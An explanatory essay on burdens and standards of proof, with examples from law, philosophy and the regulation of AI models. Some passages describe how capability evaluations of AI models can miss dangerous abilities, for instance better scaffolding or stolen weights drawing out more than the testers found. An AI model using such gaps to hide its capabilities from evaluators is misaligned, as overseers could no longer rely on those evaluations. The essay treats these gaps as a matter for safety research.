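# Who must prove that content or an AI system is not harmful

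## What a burden of proof is and what it means to prove a negative

A burden of proof is a rule that determines which party must establish a disputed fact, and which party loses if the fact stays in doubt. Courts need such a rule because they have to decide cases even when nobody knows what happened, and regulators who approve films or drugs face much the same problem. The rule matters most when someone has to prove a negative, for example that a drug has no serious side effect.

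When an American prosecutor charges a bookseller with selling an obscene novel, she must prove, among other things, that the novel as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Supreme Court set this requirement in Miller v. California (1973). The bookseller does not have to offer any defense. If the jurors are unsure whether the novel has such value, they must acquit him.

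Suppose a statute forbids a company to release an AI model until it has shown that the model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon. This would go somewhat further than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The company cannot run the decisive experiment, which would be to give the model to an amateur and see whether they build a weapon, so it has to test something related. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of checking whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. If the results leave the regulator unsure, the company is not allowed to release the model.

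Both the prosecutor and the company have to prove that something is missing, but their positions differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. Doubt helps the bookseller but hurts the company because the law allocates the burden differently in the two cases. The kind of absence they have to prove also differs, since the novel is finished and twelve people can read all of it, while nobody can try every prompt on a model.

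### Two duties under one name

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the court to consider an issue. A party who doesn't meet this burden loses the issue before the court weighs the evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker of a claim. The party who has this burden loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or absent.

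Lawyers confused the two for a long time, and the difference could decide whether someone was paid. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries et al*, Justice O'Connor (1994) wrote for a six-to-three majority of the US Supreme Court about the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, under which a claimant for disability benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years, claimed benefits for black lung disease. The administrative judge found the evidence evenly balanced on whether he had the disease and on whether it had totally disabled him, and so decided both points in his favor. The Supreme Court held that federal law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the award, so on the same evidence the claimant must lose.

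Writers still use "burden of proof" in different senses. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an article on how courts divide the work of presenting evidence, uses the phrase for what most textbooks call the burden of production.

Ondecko's case also involved a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion that legally follows from a simple fact unless the other party disproves it. He had to show that his illness came from the mines. Under the department's regulations, if a miner with black lung disease had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the work was presumed to have caused the disease. Such a presumption lets a claimant prove something easy (years of employment) instead of something hard (the cause of the damage), and leaves the hard part to the opponent.

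The burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different parties, even over a single issue. The summary *§ 4.05 Key Points* gives self-defence as an example. In some American jurisdictions, the accused must first produce evidence that he acted in self-defence. If he does, the prosecution must then persuade the jury that he did not act in self-defence.

In criminal law, who must prove a fact depends partly on whether it is an element of the crime or a defence. Elements are the facts that make up the legal definition of the offence, and the accuser must prove every one. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) gives the example of bribing a witness, where the accuser must prove that someone was due to testify under oath in a particular proceeding, that the defendant gave, offered or promised that person something of value, and that he meant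 to influence the testimony or keep the witness away. A defence, such as self-defence, is a further fact that can clear the accused even if all the elements are true. The accused must at least raise it, and sometimes must prove it as well. In 1987 the US Supreme Court, by five to four, allowed Ohio to make a defendant prove her own claim of self-defence.

So legislators can shift a burden by rewording a statute. If "lacks serious value" is part of the definition of obscenity, the prosecutor has to prove it. If the statute instead banned explicit novels and made an exception for those with serious value, it would target the same novels, but the bookseller would have to raise the issue of a novel's value and perhaps prove that value.

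### When the evidence gives out

The burden of persuasion determines who loses when nobody can establish what happened. *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (Leggatt, 2023), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discusses the case of the *Popi M*, a ship that sank suddenly in deep water in the Mediterranean, in near perfect weather, after the sea flooded her engine room through a hole in the plating. Her owners claimed on a policy that covered perils of the sea and suggested that she had hit a submarine. The insurers replied that the plating had failed after years of wear, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge found the submarine improbable and the insurers' account close to impossible, so he accepted the owners' explanation. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed him because he had overlooked a third option, which was to find that the owners had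 not proved their case. The owners bore the burden of proof, so they recovered nothing. If the policy had covered every loss except those the insurers could prove were due to wear, the insurers would have had to pay on the same evidence.

Leggatt concludes from this that the burden of proof is a tie-breaker for exactly equal probabilities only in theory, since he finds it hard to imagine any judge arriving at them. In practice, it decides cases in which the evidence is too thin to support a reasonable finding either way. Lord Hoffmann said in the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008) that the law "operates a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1", and the value is 0 if the party who bears the burden fails to discharge it.

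The default outcome is what happens if nobody proves anything. In the bookseller's case, the default is acquittal, and in the AI company's case, the model stays in the laboratory. Whoever sets the default also chooses whether to risk wrongful restriction (blocking something harmless) or wrongful release (allowing something harmful) when the evidence is inconclusive.

### How sure the decision-maker must be

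The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be before the party with the burden succeeds. American law has three main standards for final decisions. The percentages in the table come from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, expressed each standard as a percentage.

| Standard | What the decision-maker must think | Typical use | Judges' average |
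|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (in England, "balance of probabilities") | More likely true than not | Ordinary civil claims | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Ending parental rights, many fraud cases | 73.4% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Firmly convinced, with no real possibility of innocence | Criminal convictions | 90.1% |

These are rough figures from a convenience sample. The same judges put "probable cause", the lower standard that police must meet for an arrest, at 49.7%, barely below preponderance.

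The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes a decision-theoretic argument for the high criminal standard of proof, which John Kaplan proposed in 1968. Let P be the probability that the accused is guilty, G the harm of acquitting a guilty person and I the harm of convicting an innocent one. A court that wants to minimize expected harm should convict when P × G is greater than (1 − P) × I, or equivalently when P is greater than I / (I + G). In a civil case the two errors are about equally harmful, so the threshold is one half. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

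Critics object that the formula leaves out the value of correct verdicts and would make the threshold vary with the seriousness of each charge, whereas the law applies one standard to all criminal cases.

Courts rarely state a standard as a number, but in 2004 the District of Columbia's appeal court relied on percentages to overturn a finding of robbery, because the only eyewitness had put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The dissenting judge called the exercise "a search for fool's gold". Leggatt is nearly as sceptical. He thinks judges can often say that one account is more probable than another, but that a figure such as 55% for a past event is mostly a personal degree of belief made to look precise.

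Numbers also call for caution because a high probability can rest on too little evidence. Leggatt asked his audience to imagine a claimant run down by a blue bus, where the only evidence against the defendant is that it operates 80% of the blue buses in town. About two thirds thought this enough to win a civil case, since 80% is well over half. Leggatt disagrees. He accepts that the probability may be 80%, but thinks the evidence is inadequate because it includes nothing about routes or timetables. On his account, the standard of proof concerns how probable a fact is on the evidence, and the burden concerns whether there is adequate evidence to judge by. Philosophers have offered many rival explanations of the bus case, but this one is useful for claims of absence. A tester who has asked a model three questions and got three useless answers may sincerely think the model is probably harmless,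 but three answers are far too little evidence to prove it.

### Three kinds of negative

Some negatives can be proved, despite the common saying that none can. "This drawer is empty" is a bounded negative: there is a limited place to look, and someone can look in all of it. Some claims about AI models are of this kind. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, are enough to show that it cannot process audio. The claim that the bookseller's novel has no serious value is also bounded, because jurors can read the whole book, though they may disagree about what counts as serious value.

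A statistical negative is a claim that something happens less often than a given rate, such as "fewer than one use in a thousand causes harm". Sampling can support it, and larger samples support it better. Leggatt imagines a jar of 100 black and white marbles. If 13 of the first 20 drawn are black, black is probably in the majority. If 40 of 70 are black, the share is smaller but the conclusion is better supported.

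The sample must resemble the cases that matter, though, and with AI it may not. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set. Real attackers, however, do not choose their tasks from that set. Statistical proof of a negative also allows for some harm. A rate just under one in a thousand would mean almost ten thousand harmful uses in ten million, which a regulator might tolerate if the harm were as minor as a headache.

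An unbounded negative, such as "no prompt, tool or later modification will bring this out", is hard to prove because the searcher has no list of places to look. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. Their best evidence comes from GPT-4 Turbo. In one benchmark, the model exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. After another team built better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

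Parties who face an unbounded negative therefore tend to narrow it. One way is to specify whose efforts count. Barnett and Thiergart observe that, for misuse by people, testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. The claim then becomes that nobody with less skill and access than the testers will succeed. They accept this in principle but doubt that the tests of 2024 met the condition. It also fails if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because the thieves can then do most of what the testers did. Another way is to leave a safety margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) grants that later modifications are difficult to rule out, and asks developers to show that the model falls so far short of being dangerous that moderate improvements would not make it dangerous. Either way, the developer proves a narrower claim than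 the original, and the decision-maker has to judge whether that is good enough.

Most disputes over proof of harmlessness depend on which of these negatives someone wants proved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a researcher, Righetti, for the view that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe with respect to that risk. The same review quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Both may well be right, because failing such a test can be decent evidence about the current model and the tested risk, but poor evidence about everything anyone might later do with the model.

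The review also describes a disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove models dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Miotti and Wasil admit that developers cannot yet provide the ideal evidence, which would show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions.

To compare an obscenity statute with a drug law or an AI bill, we need to know who carries the burden of proof in each, what they must prove, to what standard, and what happens if they fail. In the bookseller's trial, the prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the novel lacks serious value, along with the other elements of the offence, or the bookseller is acquitted. The AI statute specifies who carries the burden and what happens if it is not met, but not exactly what must be proved. "Cannot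 help an amateur" could refer to the model as tested, the model in ordinary use, or the model after anything a determined stranger might do to it. Until someone settles which, the company cannot know how much evidence is enough under any standard of proof.

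## How the party who carries the burden is chosen

Legislators often state in a statute who carries the burden of proof. When they do not, the courts have to choose. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in 2005 in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a case about a federal law that entitles disabled children to a suitable public education. Parents who think the school's plan for their child is inadequate can demand a hearing, but the law does not specify who carries the burden of persuasion there. The Court gave it to the party who seeks relief, in this case the parents. Justice Stevens wrote separately that everyone involved accepted that no single principle settles all such cases.

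Courts have several reasons for placing the burden on one party or the other. *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a textbook chapter from Carolina Academic Press, lists policy, possession of the evidence and probabilities, with convenience as a possible fourth. Older writers also appealed to the difference between asserting and denying, and to a preference for leaving things as they are. These reasons usually favor the same party, and the hard cases are those where they conflict.

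### Assertion and change

The Roman jurist Paulus held that the burden of proof lies on the person who affirms a fact, not on the person who denies it (*Digest XXII, 3, 2*). This rule is sensible in a simple dispute over money. If a man says his neighbor owes him a hundred dollars, he should have to show that he lent it, because otherwise anyone could invent a debt and make a stranger disprove it.

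The maxim is less useful when both sides affirm something, as when a manufacturer says that a drug is safe and its critics say that it is harmful. In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, the philosophers Dare and Kingsbury (2008) describe a man, Tim, who hires a handyman to clean his upstairs gutters. The handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own and says it is safe. Dare and Kingsbury think Tim should have to back this up because a fall is much worse than a dirty gutter, not because he made the assertion. If the handyman had spoken first and said "that ladder looks dangerous", it would be odd to make him prove it before he could refuse to climb.

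A second old reason is that whoever wants a change should justify it. Richard Whately, an Anglican clergyman and logician, gave the classic account in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). He thought there was a presumption in favor of existing institutions because change is not good in itself. Such a presumption means only that the favored side prevails until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, not that it is probably right. Whately compared the favored party to troops in a fortress, who might be strong enough to hold the walls but lose if they came out to fight. An accused man who forgets that he need not prove his innocence, and tries to, may make a sound position look weak.

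Placing the burden on the party who wants to change the existing state of affairs fits most lawsuits, since a claimant asks the court to take money from one person and give it to another. But which party wants a change depends on what we count as the existing state of affairs. Suppose a distributor wants to show a new film and a censor objects. Nobody has shown the film yet, so the distributor seems to be seeking a change. If people are generally free to show films, however, the censor is the one seeking a change. We have to decide which liberties people start with before we can say which party that is.

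### The likelier answer

Courts presume that a posted letter reached its address and that someone missing without explanation for seven years is dead. Economists argue that such presumptions save effort. When a statement is nearly always true, it takes less work to let people challenge it in the rare cases where it is false than to require proof every time. Accusers normally carry the burden partly because most people obey the law most of the time.

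But a general frequency alone is weak support for a finding about a particular person. Leggatt's objection to the blue-bus claim also applies here. And for a new kind of product, there may be no frequency to consult.

### Access to the evidence

Giving the burden to the party who knows the facts often seems fair. In *Morrison v. California* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted this argument in principle but explained why it failed on the facts in that case.

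California's Alien Land Law barred most immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship from farming land. Federal law at the time allowed only white people and people of African birth or descent to become naturalized, so the ban covered Japanese immigrants but not people of Japanese descent born in the United States, who were citizens. Prosecutors charged two men, Morrison and Doi, with conspiring to put Doi on farmland. They proved that Doi had used the land under an agreement with Morrison, but proved nothing about Doi's race or birthplace. Under the statute, once prosecutors had shown that someone occupied the land and had alleged that he was ineligible for citizenship, the defence had to prove that he was a citizen or could become one. The trial judge convicted both men and gave them two-year suspended sentences.

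In an earlier case, the Court had upheld a neighboring section of the same law. Under that section, the state first had to prove that the occupant belonged to an excluded race, and the occupant then had to prove that he was nevertheless a citizen. Justice Cardozo defended that arrangement on the ground that an honest defendant could usually show where he was born, while the state would be nearly helpless because only the man himself and perhaps some unwilling relatives would know his life history. He wrote that the burden may shift only if the state has proved enough to make it fair to demand an explanation, or if the accused is so much better placed to know the facts that the shift helps the accuser without causing the accused hardship.

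The convictions of Morrison and Doi failed both tests. Farming is not suspicious, so the state had proved nothing that called for an explanation. Morrison was no better informed than the prosecutors, since he might have arranged the lease by telephone or through an agent without ever meeting his tenant. Conspiracy requires at least two people with guilty knowledge, so Doi's conviction could not stand without Morrison's.

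Cardozo then considered whether it was fair to make a tenant prove his own race. He thought the state rarely needed this help, because jurors could look at the defendant and witnesses could testify about his origins. Shifting the burden would matter only when a defendant had mixed ancestry that nobody could see, and such a person often would not know of it himself. Cardozo imagined a laborer born in Canada whose parents seemed to be of mixed black and white descent, but who had one Filipino grandparent. If this man could say only that he did not know his ancestry, the statute would make him a criminal.

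So the burden would have mattered only to people who couldn't meet it. Access to the evidence is a good reason to put the burden on a party who can easily find the answer, such as a doctor who must produce a license, but a much weaker reason when the question merely concerns that party. A company can hold every record of how it built an AI model and still not know everything the model can do. The Court limited its decision to criminal trials, however, and left open whether the same reasoning holds in civil cases.

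Dare and Kingsbury discuss two everyday rules that seem to conflict. A taxpayer has to prove what he earned because he keeps the records, but the buyer of a used car traditionally has to find its faults, even though the seller has driven it for years. They argue that the seller has a motive to hide what he knows, so relying on the buyer's suspicion is cheaper than policing every small sale. Taxpayers have a motive to hide things too, so the difference may be that the tax office can impose its own estimate if a taxpayer stays silent, while a seller who stays silent may still get his price.

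### The cost of evidence, and when a burden forces disclosure

In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier turn the argument about access into a formula. They consider a claimant who says that the defendant was careless. Both parties know what the evidence shows, it is cheap enough to be worth presenting, and neither can present only half of it. Whoever has the burden will present the evidence if it helps and stay silent if it doesn't. The opponent will always stay silent, since speaking would cost money and gain nothing. To keep costs down, a court should therefore burden the claimant if

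P(careless) × claimant's cost < P(careful) × defendant's cost.

In one example, defendants are careful 90% of the time, and presenting the evidence costs the defendant $1,000 and the claimant $1,500. Putting the burden on the claimant costs 0.1 × $1,500, or $150, on average, while putting it on the defendant costs 0.9 × $1,000, or $900. The claimant should therefore carry the burden, even though presenting the evidence costs her more. The answer changes only if the court already knows of something that is more than six times as likely when people are careless as when they are careful, such as a surgeon leaving an instrument inside a patient.

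This explains quite well why claimants usually carry the burden and why courts make exceptions. But it assumes that both sides already know the answer and that the court reaches the right result whoever has the burden, so the choice affects only costs. These assumptions fit a car crash better than a new drug, whose effects nobody knows before clinical trials. In a companion article, *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, Hay also includes the cost of wrong outcomes.

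The same model shows how a burden can force a party to reveal what it knows. Suppose a reliable videotape shows whether the defendant was careless, and the court knows he could easily produce it. If he has the burden and produces nothing, the court can infer that the tape is bad for him, so he has to show it or lose. Hay and Spier note that this inference works whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%, so the standard alone cannot determine who should lose when nobody produces anything.

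A defendant's silence proves little if he has no tape, doesn't know what it shows, or would have to spend more to produce it than the case is worth. The inference also assumes that he cannot edit the tape. A drug company that ran ten trials might mislead the court by presenting only the three that went well. Even when these assumptions hold, the burden brings out only the favorable evidence, and the court must guess at the rest. A regulator who wants to read unfavorable test results needs a separate duty to disclose them.

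A legal duty to share information can weaken the case for moving the burden of proof to the party that knows more. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that the school district should carry the burden because it knew more than they did. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the law already required schools to share information with parents.

The burden of proof also affects how people behave before they get to court. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, the incentives for good conduct are strongest if the other party carries the burden. This would count against making a factory prove it was careful, even though the factory has the records.

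### Which error is worse

None of these reasons accounts for how bad a wrong answer would be. Dare and Kingsbury's ladder suggests a way to include this. The reasoning is the same as in Kaplan's argument about criminal convictions, but applied to releasing a product.

Let p be the probability that the product is harmful, R the cost of wrongful restriction and A the cost of wrongful release. As with convictions, we compare the expected costs of the two mistakes, p × A for release and (1 − p) × R for restriction. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

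p × A > (1 − p) × R.

Adding p × R to both sides gives p × (R + A) > R, and therefore

p > R / (R + A).

The table applies this rule to a product that has a 20% chance of being harmful.

| R | A | Restrict when p exceeds | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of restriction | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Restrict |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Release |
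| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | Release |

In the first row, we keep the product off the market even though it is probably harmless. In the last row, we would release it unless p exceeded 0.9, even if it were probably harmful.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of R to A, so it stays the same if both double. Kaplow (2012) observes of criminal trials, in *Burden of Proof*, that high stakes alone don't justify a stricter standard, because they make mistakes in both directions worse. Someone who says that the stakes are too high to take chances must also show that one error is worse than the other.

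The formula's result is also only as reliable as the values put into it. If A is 999,999 times R, the threshold is one in a million, and hardly any feasible test could show that the risk is that small. People who disagree about whether to release a product will usually also disagree about A, and there may be no neutral way to measure it.

The formula sets a standard of proof but does not determine who has the burden. With a threshold of 0.1, a statute could let a company sell its product unless the regulator shows that the probability of harm is above 10%, or ban the product unless the company shows that the probability is 10% or less. Both statutes give the same result if there is a good estimate of p. If there is no evidence at all, the product is on sale under the first statute and off the market under the second. The choice between them therefore matters most when evidence is missing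 or expensive, which is also when the other reasons, such as who could get the evidence most cheaply, are relevant.

### How the rule changes behavior

The discussion so far has treated the cases as fixed. Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, thinks this is the main mistake in traditional accounts of proof, because people know the rule and adjust their behavior to it. If courts punish on weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also deter more harmless ones, because people who have done nothing wrong become more likely to lose by mistake. Lawyers call this second effect chilling. For example, a bookseller may decide not to stock a respectable novel because they cannot predict what a jury will think of it.

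On Kaplow's account, the right threshold depends on how many people a small change in it would deter from harmful acts and from harmless ones, and on how much harm or good those acts do. Weak evidence should be enough if the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity would be discouraged. Strong evidence should be required if the harm is small, most offenders would offend anyway, and many harmless acts could be deterred. These factors have little to do with whether the defendant in court is more likely guilty than not.

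If police investigate only after a crime has happened, a stricter standard of proof could increase the number of wrongful convictions. It protects each innocent defendant, but it also deters less crime, so there are more investigations and more innocent people come under suspicion. Kaplow claims only that this is plausible and doesn't estimate how often it happens. He also shows why the ratio of correct to mistaken convictions is a poor measure of a legal system. If deterrence were perfect, there would be no guilty people to convict, so every conviction would be a mistake.

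Some studies of incentives reach more conventional conclusions. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that the ordinary civil standard can give people efficient incentives to take care. When the standard leads to inefficient results, telling courts who has the burden helps. Kaplow attributes such differences to earlier models, which mostly leave out chilling and consider only how careful people are or whether they commit a harmful act.

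Licensing is different because the decision is about what someone may do next. Here Kaplow accepts something close to the error-cost rule. An examiner should be more certain before licensing a driver who will carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary license. But licensing also affects earlier choices. If approval is hard to get, pharmaceutical companies will invest less in research, and some of the drugs they never develop would have been safe. The harm from wrongful restriction therefore includes the loss of harmless products that nobody submits, which are hard to count. Kaplow admits that the data needed to set thresholds this way are not readily available.

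He also argues for strict standards because officials may act in bad faith. They may want to use the courts against political opponents, and demanding strong evidence makes this harder. The chilling effect is especially harmful here because fear of such prosecutions can silence the opposition. This reason for placing the burden on the state would hold even if the state had better access to the evidence than the accused.

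### Acting on a claim and believing it

*On Presumption* (1983), by the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, gives an account that accommodates most of these reasons. It treats a presumption as a rule for people who have to act before they know the facts. For example, a court can presume that a man missing for seven years is dead and divide his estate, without having to believe that he is dead. What such a rule should presume depends partly on what is likely and partly on which mistake is easier to accept.

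Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid weighing mistakes in this way, even though they mostly want to know what is true. A scientist never has complete proof of a hypothesis, so she has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared two claims, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We rightly want much better evidence for the first. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. If so, a laboratory could supply p and a regulator could compare it with R/(R + A). Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% is accepting a claim about the probability, so she still has to decide whether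 her evidence is good enough.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about how many showed cancer. Routinely classifying borderline slides as cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, while routinely classifying them as non-cancerous makes harm to the public more likely. Choices about which error to risk may therefore already have affected p by the time it reaches the regulator. In later work, Douglas limited the role of values. They can help determine how much evidence is enough, but a scientist may not treat them as evidence and accept a conclusion because she would like it to be true.

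Other philosophers worry that people argue about the burden of proof when they should be arguing about the question itself. Richard Gaskins made this complaint in *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992). If an advocate can get an audience to accept that his view stands until someone refutes it, he has much less to prove and can win by an argument from ignorance. According to *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), an article on Gaskins, he considers courts a special case because they deliberately exclude some information, such as third-hand reports and lay opinions on technical matters, and burdens of proof make up for the resulting ignorance. A public controversy usually has no judge to decide who has the burden, so each side assigns it to the other.

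Dare and Kingsbury argue that uneven burdens are usually legitimate only where people value something else more than the truth. A criminal court, for example, treats the accused as innocent to protect his rights, without taking a position on whether he is innocent. In inquiries that aim at truth, they argue, everyone who makes a claim should normally have to support it. They think medicine got this wrong with stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, doctors blamed excess acid. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, found evidence that a bacterium was responsible, but a gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting, one of eight rejections among 67 submissions. Their 1988 controlled trial supported the bacterial theory, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

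Dare and Kingsbury report the reply that the existing drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within weeks and had fewer side effects than the proposed antibiotics. A doctor could therefore reasonably have demanded strong evidence before changing a patient's treatment. They concede that science and safety can overlap in such cases, and if Rudner is right, the overlap is larger than they allow. Still, a doctor's caution about prescribing antibiotics was no reason to think that bacteria did not cause ulcers. Similarly, a censor who bans a film because its distributor could not prove it harmless has followed a rule for cases of doubt, and has not found that the film is harmful.

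## What evidence can show that something is absent

A film distributor who has to prove that his film is harmless may object that nobody can prove a negative. Standage (2011), a journalist at *The Economist*, raises the same objection for new technologies in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*. He has often heard people demand proof that some technology does no harm. He thinks such proof is as impossible as proof that there are no black swans, because a search that finds none may have missed one.

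In *You Can Prove a Negative*, the philosopher Steven Hales (2005) claims that the saying "you can't prove a negative" is false, and that we can prove negatives to the same extent that we can prove anything else. Some of his arguments in a 2007 version of the essay are purely logical. Logicians can prove the law of non-contradiction, which is the negative claim that no statement is both true and false. You can also turn any positive claim into a negative one, so if you can prove that you exist, you can prove that you are not nonexistent. These arguments refute the saying as a law of logic, but they wouldn't help the distributor much.

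Hales's example of unicorns is more useful. If unicorns had existed, they would have left traces in the fossil record, and there are none, so unicorns never existed. Someone could question these premises, but Hales replies that people can question the premises of any argument, whether or not its conclusion is negative. Similarly, if people scour the world for Bigfoot and find nothing, a believer can still say it is hiding in the next stand of trees. Hales accepts that the search doesn't give us certainty, but he argues that no reasoning from experience does, including our reasons for expecting water rather than chocolate from the kitchen tap.

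Hales is right that negative wording doesn't make a claim harder to prove. "All swans are white" and "no swan is any other color" make the same claim. The difficulty comes from how many cases a claim covers. One bird is enough to show that black swans exist, but someone who says there are none has to account for every swan. Standage's asymmetry between proving danger and proving safety is therefore real. One poisoned customer may prove that a product is dangerous, but no number of healthy customers can make it certain that the next will be fine. Evidence can still support a claim of safety without making it certain.

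Many people want certainty. In *Arguing from Ignorance*, Cummings (2020) describes her survey of 879 members of the British public, which asked about a food additive that people had eaten for 40 years without ill effects. One man answered that this "suggests safety, but doesn't constitute proof of it". Cummings thinks such answers set the bar too high. She cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who distinguished certainty beyond reasonable doubt from certainty beyond any possible doubt. Even a criminal court does not require the second. But the man may have had a point, because how much the 40 years prove depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm. If the additive had caused a few extra cases of a common cancer each year, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

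### Russell's teapot and Flew's presumption

In his 1952 essay *Is There a God?*, Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell thought it would be absurd for the claimant to conclude that other people had no right to doubt it. He was comparing the teapot to religious dogma, and argued that we can decline to believe a claim without disproving it.

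Most of us go further and believe that there is no such teapot, because we know that people make teapots and that nobody is likely to have launched one into that orbit. A search couldn't justify this belief, since the teapot is said to be too small for telescopes to detect. If the claim were about a pebble of the same size, telescopes would be just as useless, but we would have no reason to deny it. Background knowledge can therefore support a claim of absence when observation can't.

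In *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972), Flew argued that debates about God should start from a position without belief. The believer would have to explain what she means by "God" and then give sufficient reasons to think God exists. Flew compared this to the presumption of innocence, which likewise takes no position on the facts. Lord Attlee, a former leader of Britain's Labour Party, had complained of a general assumption that welfare applicants were frauds until they proved otherwise. Flew replied that an office can ask applicants to prove their entitlement without assuming that most are cheats.

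Flew thought the old maxim about affirming and denying was too weak to support his presumption of atheism by itself. He defended the presumption as a policy for finding out whether anyone knows that God exists. Knowledge requires good grounds, so whoever claims it should produce them. People with other aims may need other presumptions. Flew accepted that someone who cares more about convicting the guilty than about sparing the innocent is rational to presume guilt. Odoj (2014), in *Is "The Presumption of Atheism" in Fact a Neutral Procedure?*, questions whether Flew demands the right things of each side, because she thinks the evidence a person needs for a belief depends on that person's circumstances.

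If we applied Flew's argument to a new drug, we would believe neither that the drug is safe nor that it is harmful until somebody gave grounds for one or the other. But a regulator must still decide whether the drug can be sold in the meantime.

### When an argument from ignorance is sound

To argue from ignorance is to conclude that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks usually list this as a fallacy. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, defended it as often reasonable, but treated the Salem witchcraft trials as an example of its abuse. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, quotes the basic pattern from a later book by Walton and two colleagues. Paraphrased, the pattern is that if A were true, people would know it, and nobody knows that A is true, so A is not true.

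Hales's argument about unicorns has nearly the same structure, as does the conclusion that a suspect is innocent because a thorough FBI investigation found nothing against him. The inference fails if the record is incomplete. For example, some of Aristotle's works are lost, so he may have discussed a subject that his surviving works never mention.

Cummings says that a sound argument from ignorance requires a source that contains all the relevant information and an extensive search of that source. She imagines checking a timetable for the train from Belfast to Dublin, which lists stops at Dundalk and Drogheda but not at Newry. Timetables show every stop, and she has read the whole entry, so she can conclude that the train does not stop at Newry. Hinton would reply that someone with a complete list is not arguing from ignorance. Someone with a full list of World Cup winners simply knows that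 Poland has never won. This disagreement is partly about words, since both lists show that something is absent from what they cover. It is harder to show absence when we have to estimate how much of the record is missing.

Hinton also rewrites Walton's first premise, because it does not specify who would know that A is true, or why. In his version, it must be reasonable to expect that reliable evidence would be available to us if A were true. He thinks most disputes will be about this premise.

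Walton also included the case of a firing range, where anyone who does not know that a gun is unloaded should treat it as loaded. Hinton rejects this sort of case, pointing out that we infer only that the gun might be loaded. A loaded gun looks the same as an empty one from a distance, so we cannot infer from our lack of evidence whether it has bullets in it. We take care because a mistake could kill someone. Tuzet (2015) makes a similar distinction in legal argument, between reasons to believe that something is absent and burdens of proof. A regulator can likewise keep an untested drug off the market as a precaution, without concluding that it is harmful.

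### How much a clean search is worth

Whether we should have expected evidence is a matter of degree, which the philosopher Elliott Sober measures with probabilities in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). He asks what follows if nobody finds a fossil intermediate between two living species. If finding one would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, not finding one must be evidence that they do not. That evidence may be very weak, though, because few animals leave fossils that anyone will ever dig up.

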